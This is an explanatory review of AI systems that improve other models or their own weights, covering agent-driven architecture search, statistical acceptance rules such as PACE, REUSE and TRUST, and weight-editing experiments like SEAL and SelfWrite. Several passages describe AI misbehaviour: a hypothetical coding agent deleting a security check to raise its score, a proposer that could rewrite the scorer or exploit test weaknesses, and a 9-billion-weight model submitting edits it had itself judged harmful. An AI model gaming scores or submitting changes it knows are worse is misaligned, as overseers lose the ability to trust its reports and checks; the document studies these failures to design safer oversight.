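The best evidence that the gains were real comes from a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog account of Karpathy's results, reports that the agent found the changes on a 12-layer network, and that on a 24-layer network they cut the "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the software project that autoresearch modifies, defines this as the time a machine with eight H100 chips takes to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. So the changes helped on a deeper network and by a different measure. But this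 was a single test of all 20 changes together, so some may have contributed nothing, and a 24-layer model is still very small by current standards.

Karpathy expects AI companies to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales." Such a loop would have to test ideas again at each size. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent work on an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. They found that some choices that had helped on small datasets hurt on a larger one, and they suggest re-testing accepted changes whenever the scale changes. They also argue that keeping or discarding one change at a time made the agent cautious, because this rule rejects any edit that lowers the score at first, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can keep such edits. This was one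 run on one problem, so it doesn't show how often changes that help at a small scale hurt at a larger one.

Validation loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Among the first three models on the nanochat leaderboard, the one with the lowest loss had the lowest score on the 22 tests, although the differences were tiny. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that optimised only for language modelling. Its winner was much better than CFDN at predicting the last words of passages from novels, but worse on other text, common-sense questions and retrieval. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model's search reduced the validation error it used as an estimate on one task from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the first design still had the lowest error on the final test. Searching for a better architecture did help on the other five tasks. Reusing the same validation data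 hundreds of times can also cause such mismatches, because some edits fit that data by chance.

Random search is still a useful comparison here. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours each on the autoresearch task and repeated every search three times. Some methods could change only 14 numerical or categorical settings, while others edited the program freely.

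| Method | Best bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B chooses the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B edits the code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 edits the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard statistical tuner | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with another statistical tuner | 0.9739 |

A language model that could only choose settings did worse than random choice. A model that could edit the code freely did much better, but it was matched by TPE, which uses past trials to estimate which settings tend to work well. The difference between TPE and Opus 4.6 is far smaller than the variation between repeated searches. The ranking might also change with runs longer than five minutes.

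Newer models have more of an advantage when structural changes matter. In *Auto-Research Arena*, TPE came last in a comparison with six agent systems running on Claude Opus 5. The goal was to reduce the use of resources such as memory or model size while keeping a minimum quality. TPE could adjust existing settings but not redesign the network. Its smallest acceptable model had 26.4 million weights, twice as many as the best agent's. A simple agent that tried one change at a time came second, ahead of several more elaborate systems.

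The Arena researchers also collected ideas from all their searches and gave them to an agent to use in a new search. This time each candidate trained for an hour, and the result beat the original program trained for the same time, with 0.9112 bits per byte against 0.9295. The short runs had produced ideas worth trying, but the agent needed longer runs to select and adapt them.

### AI4AI-Bench: a visible estimate and a hidden result

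An agent that relies on a quick estimate may submit a change that makes the final result worse. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its ten tasks concern training algorithms rather than architectures, but the problem is the same. An agent has four hours on one powerful AI chip to improve the algorithm in an existing research project, and it can check a quick estimate any number of times. The researchers then run its code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and apply a final test that the agent could not run.

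To compare tasks, they convert each result to a scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Above the original's level,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (perfect − original)

One task is to remove weights from a language model with as little damage as possible. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and perfect prediction would give 1. The original method left the model with a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reduced it to 13.0. Chi and colleagues compare perplexities on a logarithmic scale, so this reduction closes 36% of the distance to perfect prediction and scores 0.42.

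Across 290 attempts by six systems, the mean score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The score was below 0.1 in 124 attempts (43%), so a loop that automatically accepted every submission would often have replaced a working algorithm with a worse one. Errors in the proxy do not explain all of these failures. Nineteen attempts produced no usable model, and others may have failed because the code behaved differently over 12 hours. A rank correlation between the proxy and the final test would help separate these causes, but Chi and colleagues do not report one.

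Some agents improved the quick estimate itself. In a task about averaging the weights of 72 image models, one agent kept the necessary data in the chip's memory and cut the time for each check from about 190 seconds to 0.38, so it could compare far more combinations. It also noted that another shortcut, which combined the models' outputs instead of their weights, did not rank the candidates reliably.

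Most submissions changed only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. The 122 that changed what or how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference does not prove that the changes caused the higher scores. Much of the difference also came from one puzzle game, in which several agents got a perfect score by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of the correct moves. Without that task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

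### Designing another network or the next searcher

ASI-Arch designs other models rather than itself. Its proposers, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, stayed the same throughout. Liu and colleagues' team and Autoresearch work the same way, so a better small model doesn't improve the next proposal. But in STOP, the improved program runs the next round. A quick score in that kind of loop has to predict both how well a candidate performs and how well it will search.

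To turn architecture search into self-modification, developers would have to build a full-size language model with the new design and have that model run the next search. The small tests would then have to predict results at a much larger scale. METR (2026) discusses this difficulty for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a set loss as quickly as possible. Techniques that help there may not help a model with more than 100 billion weights. METR also cites research finding that the largest gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more at larger scale. A search that tests only small models is likely to undervalue those innovations.

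Some small-scale discoveries carry over to large models. Muon, a method for updating weights that a person invented for the speedrun, later helped to train the language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Agents have contributed less so far. METR found that four of the contest's 77 records up to March 2026 were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. It rated none of the four as a deep idea, though it considers four too few for a fair comparison with people. In about 10,000 runs on another version of the contest, the company Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new records set by people to keep improving. Those results fit the low scores on RSI Bench for pre-training, which is the part of AI development where a new architecture would have to show a benefit.

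## How much evidence to require before keeping a change

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps an edit if a five-minute run produces a lower (better) score, and AIDE² replaces its research agent whenever a rewrite gets a higher grade. Both keep any change that improves the score, a rule researchers call greedy acceptance. The rule is reasonable for a single large improvement, but a self-modifying system applies it tens or hundreds of times, often to changes that do nothing.

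Suppose the incumbent and a candidate are equally good, and on ten of the test problems, exactly one of them succeeds. Each version is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, so the candidate wins at least six of the ten with a probability of 386/1,024, or about 38%. If the proposer suggests 50 such useless changes, a loop that accepts any candidate with at least six wins will accept about 19 of them and log them as improvements.

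*Masked Erosion* (2026) notes that if two identical versions tie with probability π, greedy acceptance keeps the candidate with probability (1 − π)/2. A larger test set slightly raises this probability because it makes ties rarer. When the two versions' results differ on 100 problems, the probability is 46%. However, a larger test set also makes the false gains smaller, and harmful changes pass less often.

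### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the overstatement that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Keeping only candidates that beat the incumbent adds to it. Suppose a change lowers the system's true score by 3 points, and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 points. The change will appear to beat the incumbent about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average about +1.6 points.

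Proposed changes often make a system worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages, or solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instructions on 600 held-out problems.

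Hu and Tang then ran a study whose plan they had fixed in advance. When they used 16 problems to select changes, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those problems than on held-out ones. With 256 problems, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The overstatement builds up when every round reuses the same problems. A lucky result stays in the incumbent's score, and the proposer may adapt later candidates to those problems. With 16 problems, the average overstatement was 9.1 points for changes accepted in the first round and had reached 13.6 by rounds 11 to 20. It may have grown slowly because a lucky incumbent is harder to beat on the same problems, which could also block real improvements.

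### PACE: testing by betting

A more careful rule is to run both versions on the same problems (a paired comparison), so that neither gets an easier set. Only the problems where their results differ count toward the comparison.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats these differences as a series of bets on the candidate. The test starts with a wealth of 1. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for each problem that only the candidate solves and by 0.5 for each problem that only the incumbent solves, and it ignores the rest. After w wins and l losses,

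wealth = 1.5^w × 0.5^l

The system accepts the candidate as soon as the candidate's wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the problems run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but seven give only 17.1. If the candidate loses once along the way, it needs ten wins, which bring its wealth to 28.8.

In the example with ten differing problems, a candidate can pass only by winning the first eight. A candidate that is only as good as the current version has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, so testing 50 such candidates would produce about 0.2 false acceptances on average, instead of 19.

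The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than its incumbent to 5%. Suppose 100 such candidates each start with a wealth of 1. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Since a win is no more likely than a loss, no bet raises expected wealth, and the expected total never exceeds 100. If candidates stop betting when they reach 20, then on average at most five can reach it, because any more would push the expected total above 100.

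Because this argument covers every point at which the test might stop, the system can check the wealth after each problem and accept the change early without raising the error rate. In an ordinary significance test, each extra check raises the error rate, because it adds another point at which a lucky streak could lead the system to accept the change.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. Fifty useless candidates could produce 2.5 false acceptances on average, and if their results were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 92%. The proof also requires the test problems to be a fair sample for the candidate being tested. When the loop reuses problems, earlier results on them have influenced the candidate, so ZayxShawn relies on experiments rather than proof.

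### PACE in experiments

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and the loop could change only their prompts. It accepted or rejected each change based on 40 school mathematics problems, and the accepted changes were checked on 120 others.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it gave a large real gain. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, depending on the model. PACE kept one change per run, the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 percentage points. With the larger model, the average gain was 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference is uncertain.

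In another experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements. PACE kept fewer than one per run. The smallest model lost about five points of accuracy under greedy acceptance, while the largest had no net loss.

The check on 120 problems is noisy, so some changes counted as false may have been small improvements. The evidence that greedy acceptance makes a system worse is weaker than the evidence that it keeps useless changes. Hu and Tang saw such damage in exploratory runs but not in their planned study.

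### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of even one false acceptance in a run. They give the run an error budget δ, such as 5%, and allow the k-th test a share of it:

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares add up to at most 5% no matter how many tests are run, so the probability of at least one false acceptance is also at most 5%.

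With PACE's bets, the kth candidate would need a wealth of 1/α_k. The first would need 40, which takes ten straight wins. The tenth would need 2,200, which takes 19, and the fiftieth would need 51,000, which takes 27.

The system must collect fresh evidence for each test, and only after finalizing the candidate. The guarantee is also narrower than Schmidhuber's because it covers whether the candidate beats the incumbent on the chosen score, but not whether switching now is better than continuing to search.

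Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine's rule on a small numerical problem in which they knew the true value of every setting. For comparison, a rule that accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick check, but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. When the researchers required more numerical accuracy, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the extra testing had no benefit.

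They also used the rule while training an image classifier. The rule accepted a lower learning rate that raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 draws from a separate pool of images. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on new draws from the pool it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the rule rejected it. In a later check on other images, it gained 0.04 points. This single run included only two decisions, too few to measure how often the rule makes mistakes.

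*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends this approach to an unlimited stream of changes. Each round produces a certificate recording the decision and how much of the error budget it used. The rule takes a cautious lower estimate of the candidate's gain, then reduces it further if the candidate's pattern of rewards differs from the incumbent's, because an accepted edit can change the situations the agent meets later, including those used to judge it.

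The individual statistical tools have published proofs, but Sengupta does not prove that their combination remains safe inside the loop. A proposer might learn to exploit weaknesses in the test, and the reduction works only if the designer knows how strongly an edit can shift the data. Sengupta also left this gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the gains in those experiments, such as solving 34 of 52 tasks instead of 29, are not evidence that the gate works.

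### Reusing a test without revealing the scores

Testing every candidate on fresh problems requires a lot of problems. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REUSE, which keeps one test set for the whole run but tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, the rule accepted. REUSE then divides the error budget among all the sequences of decisions that the proposer could have seen.

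Suppose each round has eight candidates, and the system has accepted two changes before round ten. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,304 possible histories, each leading to a particular set of new candidates. The rule reserves part of the error budget for every history, so it allows for whatever the proposer may have learned from earlier decisions. With a 5% error budget for the whole run, a single comparison in round ten gets an error level of about two in a billion.

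This strict requirement worked in an experiment with large test sets. A language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies land by its forest cover. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, greedy acceptance wrongly accepted 75 changes, nearly a fifth of all it accepted, and REUSE wrongly accepted none. By the end, greedy acceptance had improved accuracy by 7.04 points and REUSE by 7.02. Dividing the budget evenly among all planned comparisons gave only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better than even division because it allows much weaker evidence in early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

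The model was improving another program rather than itself, so this shows that the statistics can work but not that a coding agent would have the resources to use them. REUSE also requires the proposer to work without scores or error logs from the test set, though the proposer can still learn from separate development problems.

### What strict rules give up

Limiting the chance of accepting even one unacceptable change can stop a self-improvement loop almost completely. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptable. Their method, TRUST, allows more total error as it accepts more changes, and a language model gives a larger share of that allowance to candidates that look promising.

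They compared several rules on two question-answering tasks and one programming task, with two language models. The figures below average the six combinations of task and model, each run five times for 30 rounds. The two Statistical Gödel Machine rows use different formulas for the margin of error.

| Acceptance rule | False share of accepted changes | Share of real improvements accepted | Final gain |
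|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

TRUST's measured results are much better than its guarantee. In these experiments, the guarantee allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to be unacceptable, and a change counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused problems, which Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate exactly from the data.

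Greedy acceptance finished close to the best rules, although almost half of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. It accepted about half of the real improvements, which made up for much of the damage. But its true score at some point fell an average of 5.0 points below an earlier level, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

In Hu and Tang's planned study, no alternative rule they tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. On question classification with 16 test problems, a conventional paired test led to 7 to 12 points less improvement.

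So far, strict rules have done more to make the record of progress reliable than to raise the final score. They make the most sense when users depend on every accepted version, or when a bad change is hard to undo. If a developer can easily discard bad versions and choose the final one by testing on fresh problems, greedy acceptance may be good enough.

Small improvements are the hardest to keep. Suppose two versions differ on 20% of problems, and the candidate wins 60% of those, a real gain of 4 percentage points. One loss more than cancels the wealth PACE gains from one win, so at this win rate its wealth tends to shrink. PACE would accept the candidate less than half the time, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Smaller bets would detect such gains more often but take longer to confirm large ones.

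The Statistical Gödel Machine gives each successive test a smaller share of its allowed error, which makes real improvements even harder to accept. In one calculation with a fixed real gain and 512 observations, a test with a 5% error level accepted the change 29% of the time, but only 4.6% of the time with the share left for the tenth test. No test with that share and number of observations could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence in any one test can be, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run, so a loop would have to collect stronger evidence over time to keep improving.

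### The cost of checking

For REUSE, the smallest real gain that the test can reliably detect is about

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

where d is the share of problems on which the versions differ, δ is the error level for that comparison and n is the number of test problems. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of problems needed. If the versions differ on 10% of problems and the real gain is 2 points, the first round needs about 3,600 problems. Round ten in the earlier example needs about 10,300. SWE-bench Verified has 500.

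The remaining gains also get smaller as a system approaches a perfect score. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that this can create a ceiling. Their basic rule allows some change in performance on tasks the agent already solves, but counts the full amount allowed as a possible loss. If the rule allows 5 points of change and measurement error adds another 3, it cannot confirm any improvement once the agent solves about 92% of its tasks. Further improvements may still exist, and a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can accept some of them.

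Even weak checks can use more tokens than the work the agent is meant to do. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that agents used to improve themselves during two sequences of about 100 software tasks each. The three methods that tested changes before adopting them used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks in every setting, up to almost four times as many. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the self-improvement tokens. In one run, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already saved, compared with 182 million to do the 89 tasks. It tested those versions on only four recent tasks at a time, which is very little evidence.

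A much simpler method kept one short note of lessons from failed tasks and adopted each revision without testing it. It matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total. Some of the differences in accuracy amount to only one or two tasks, so the reduction in tokens is clearer than any gain in accuracy. The task sequences were also short, and an improvement that uses many tokens might be worthwhile over thousands of tasks.

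Despite these results, larger changes may still need testing. The next revision can correct a bad note, but a faulty edit to the agent's code may stop the agent from working. Paired tests need only the two versions' results, so the same trade-off applies when a system edits its own weights.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

A statistical test can show that a candidate scores higher, but not that the score measures what the designers want. For example, a coding agent that deletes a slow security check may finish more tasks within the time limit. Suppose the new version's results differ from the old one's on 10% of problems, and it does better on 70% of those. A test on 40 problems would produce only about four differences, too few for PACE to accept the deletion. With 5,000 problems, PACE would almost certainly accept it. More data makes the decision more reliable as judged by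 the score, so it also makes a harmful change that raises the score more likely to pass.

Averages can hide losses in the same way. In *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a language model repeatedly edited prompts for several kinds of reasoning task. In 13 of 30 runs that didn't check each kind of task separately, performance on one kind fell badly at some point while the average rose. This happened in none of 30 runs when the rule for keeping a change also compared each kind of task with its starting level or its best level so far.

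These checks protect only what someone has decided to measure. A stricter test of task scores would not have revealed that the robot arm in Yang and Xu's study was touching the table. Statistical certainty also doesn't help if the proposer can change the scoring program or read the answers, because the test then confirms that the score rose even though the score no longer measures performance.

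## Models that edit their own weights and test the result

A change to a model's weights is much harder to inspect than a change to its prompt, which a developer can read. A weight change can also alter answers on any subject, including ones that nobody tested. Systems that let a model change its own weights therefore depend heavily on the tests that follow each change.

### SEAL and forgetting

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, updates a model's weights by gradient training on data the model writes itself. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and lists statements that follow from it. Fine-tuning on those statements adjusts an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is used as the reward for the statements.

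The system uses this reward to teach the model to write better training data. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five sets of statements for each of 50 passages, and the system trained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested it. The system then fine-tuned the model to write statements more like those in the best set for each passage. Training and testing one copy takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 trials in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another.

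Without the passage, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7% before the two rounds and 47.0% after them, slightly more than the 46.3% from statements written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The reward covers only the newest passage, so it doesn't fall when training on a set of statements erases older facts. When the researchers gave SEAL a sequence of passages and updated the same weights each time, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, although the model did not collapse completely. SEAL also needs somebody to supply questions with each passage. The researchers suggest that the model could write them itself, but its changes would then be judged using its own questions.

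Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added an acceptance rule to SEAL's updates. Before an update becomes permanent, the rule measures how much the model has forgotten. If the loss exceeds a fixed limit, the system shrinks the update until it fits, or rejects it. They compared three measures of forgetting over sequences of eight updates:

- the drop in correct answers about earlier passages, with a limit of 7 percentage points;
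- the drop in the model's confidence in its own answers;
- the change in the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes.

The first measure led to the largest total gain in accuracy, though all three let the model's output probabilities shift by similar amounts. This is unsurprising, since the first measure and the final comparison both count correct answers. The weakness of the confidence measure is that a model that has become confidently wrong would pass. The comparison is also rough, because Hoy and Celik evaluated each rule twice and present the better result.

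### How a model rewrites its weights without training

In November 2026, several groups described models that write the new weights directly. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and asked it to get better at mathematics. At the start of a session, the unedited model answers 256 practice problems and the software reports how it failed. In one session, about 80% of the answers hit the limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing, but nearly all of the finished answers were correct.

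The model then writes code that reads and overwrites its weight matrices. It may also request up to 20 rounds of running itself. Some of these return its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, so the model can compare answers that finish with answers that don't. In that session it took the average difference between the two kinds as a direction u, scaled to length 1, and weakened one layer's output along it by 5%:

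W_new = W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

where W is a weight matrix. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, so every new value comes from the model's code.

Other rounds are paired tests of the edited and unedited versions, with the same random seeds for both. For problem i, let d_i be the share of answers that the edited version gets right minus the share that the unedited version gets right. The test reports the average of these differences, d, over m problems, with the standard error

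SE = √( Σ(d_i − d)² / (m(m − 1)) )

The formula treats each problem as one observation, because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each answer separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

The first sessions relied on these tests alone. The edit above gained 7.3 points on 39 practice problems that the model had also used to find the edit. On 490 new problems, with a longer token limit, it gained 1.1 points.

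Later sessions added the check on reserved problems. The software runs both versions on 256 of these problems and shows the model the result. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions with this check.

| Session | Gain on the reserved problems (± standard error) | Model's decision | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | +0.5 |
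| 2 | +6.6 ± 1.5 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 ± 1.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 ± 1.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | +6.6 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit left to check | Withdraw | Not tested |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1). Session 1's edit had the same result on the reserved problems, but its gain on new ones was too small to distinguish from zero. The check helped stop doubtful edits but could not rank the promising ones. It used far fewer answers than the final test and a quarter of the token limit. The two edits that the model withdrew after the check might also have helped a little.

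Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without a comparison between them. Fan and colleagues describe the accuracy of the model in use as only rising over the sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Only one of the six possible orders of the three submitted edits gives a steady rise. The experiment produced three separate edits of the same model, at least two of them real improvements, and did not test whether an edited model can improve itself further.

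Much of the gain seems to come from more answers finishing within the token limit. The share that hit the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1% with session 8's edit, so a higher limit might have reduced the advantage.

A second experiment shows how an overall improvement can include harmful changes. The researchers took a copy of the model and overwrote part of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. When the researchers applied only the change to the faulty matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. The model had tested the whole repair against a copy that solved nothing, so the repair passed easily even though the 19 other changes made it worse. In later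 sessions, the researchers instructed the model to test the parts of an edit separately.

### SelfWrite: merging the largest positive gain

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which the edited model writes the next edit. SelfWrite starts with Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the model reviews its answers to 500 fresh problems, and eight independent sessions each produce one candidate edit. A program then tests every candidate on the same set of 500 hidden problems, with four answers to each. If the largest gain is above zero, the program permanently adds the edit that produced it to the weights. Later sessions receive counts of the hidden problems each candidate fixed or broke, but never the problems themselves.

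Over five generations, the gains on the hidden problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points, or net gains of 24, 10, 2, 14 and 0 correct answers out of 2,000 per test. The loop accepted the four edits with positive gains, including the one that gained two correct answers.

Accuracy on the problems used for selection rose by 2.50 points in total, from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 other problems not used in the loop, it rose by 1.45 points (29 answers), from 76.30% to 77.75%. The winner's curse is one likely reason for the difference.

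Zhang and Li give no error ranges for these gains, but the intervals that Fan and colleagues report for their 490 problems allow a rough estimate, since they imply standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9 points. If each SelfWrite comparison has a standard error of 0.7 points, or 14 answers, a gain of two answers is almost no evidence of improvement. Five generations of eight sessions produce up to 40 candidates. Even if none of them changed the model's true accuracy, the highest-scoring one would beat the starting model by about 1.1 points, assuming the same standard error and independent errors. The difference between the two totals was 1.05 points, so selection could explain all of it.

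Ordinary chance could also explain the 1.05-point difference. If both totals have a standard error of 0.7 points, the standard error of their difference is about 1.0, so a difference of 1.05 would be unremarkable even without selection. The data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The 1.45-point gain is the better estimate of real progress because nothing selected for it, and it is about two standard errors above zero. SelfWrite probably improved the model, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 3 points.

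It is also unclear which edits helped. The system scored every generation on the untouched problems, but Zhang and Li report only the first and last models' scores. The original model wrote the first edit, which produced almost half of the gain on the selection problems. If that edit also produced most of the gain on the untouched problems, the experiment provides little evidence about whether edited models remain good editors.

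### Four nights in a simulated household

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), by many of the researchers behind the mathematics sessions, tests the method on an agent that acts over many steps. The agent, again Qwen3.5-27B, carries out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It has 50 steps for each task and 512 tokens for each reply. If it is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit, it takes no action and wastes the step.

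Between periods of work, in a session the researchers call a night, the agent reads the record of 128 practice tasks, edits its weights and runs paired tests. The software labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. If the agent selects an edit to keep, the software compares the two versions on 256 reserved tasks. The instructions allow the agent to submit the edit only if the failure it set out to fix has clearly become rarer and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

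The agent kept one edit in four nights, a change on the second night to one weight matrix out of 1,184 tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights. On the reserved tasks, wasted steps fell by 6.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and completed tasks rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1. A rule requiring an improvement of two standard errors in completed tasks would have narrowly rejected this edit. The instructions instead let the agent rely on the more precise measure, wasted steps, and used task completion as a safeguard, because an agent can also waste fewer steps by acting hastily and failing.

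The improvement held up on tasks that had not been used on any night. With 48 new random seeds per task, completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain. This was the second test of the edit, after a first test with eight seeds per task was noisy, but the result is too strong (p < 0.0001) to be explained by the extra attempt.

On the fourth night, the agent again completed more tasks in its small tests, but the gain never exceeded two standard errors. There was no gain on the reserved tasks. Without them, the agent could easily have kept an edit that did nothing. Instead, it withdrew the edit and wrote that the earlier improvements were "likely overfitting to the specific games used for analysis."

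Unlike the mathematics sessions, each night starts with the previous night's weights. The agent could therefore have built on the successful edit on the third and fourth nights, but it found nothing worth adding. The upgrade lasted because the agent left it alone, so the four nights do not yet show that gains accumulate.

### Smaller models and worse tests

Both studies also tried smaller Qwen3.5 models. In the mathematics sessions below, the software did not yet check edits on reserved problems.

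| Size (billions of weights) | Mathematics | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% of its code runs failed; it never tested itself and made no edit | Had no night, because it completed too few tasks for tests to measure a change |
| 4 | The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 paired tests; the model kept adding edits, then withdrew them all at the end | 14 of 15 paired tests went clearly against its edits; it withdrew |
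| 9 | Ran 18 paired tests and submitted an edit that ruined it | Ran no tests; withdrew after the software's check |
| 27 | Withdrew its first edit; a second gained 1.1 points | Kept one edit in four nights |

The 9-billion-weight model's mathematics edit reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to 0%. Afterward, every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit. The model had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong. Its score on those problems started at zero and could not fall, so repeating the tests would not have revealed the damage. The model submitted the changes even though it had concluded that they "made things worse or had no effect".

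The household study suggests that an automatic check can make up for some of this. The model of the same size wrote its request for a test into a variable in its code, where the software could not act on it, and waited for results that never came. When its turns ran out, the software ran the comparison on reserved tasks anyway, and the model withdrew its edit. The two tasks are very different, so this is not a controlled comparison. The apparent effect of size is also uncertain, because each smaller model had at most one complete session per task, while the largest had at least ten in mathematics.

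### Who decides

The systems differ in how much of the final decision they leave to the model.

| System | Evidence for the decision | Who decides | Where the next round starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, on a sequence of passages | None | Nobody; every update stays | Updated weights |
| SEAL with Hoy and Celik's rule | Forgetting of earlier passages | Fixed rule | Updated weights |
| Mathematics sessions with a check | 256 reserved problems | The model | Original weights |
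| SelfWrite | 500 hidden problems | Fixed rule | Updated weights |
| Household agent | 256 reserved tasks | The agent, following written criteria | Updated weights |

Letting the model decide did not always lead to more lenient decisions. In sessions 5 and 6, the 27-billion-weight model withdrew edits that had gained 0.2 points on the reserved problems. SelfWrite's rule accepts any positive gain, so it could have accepted both. But a fixed rule requiring a gain of about two standard errors would have made the same choice as the model in all five sessions that reached the check, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's judgement added anything at that stage. A fixed rule would also have stopped the 9-billion-weight model's edit, because even a small test on ordinary problems would have shown that its score had fallen to 0%.

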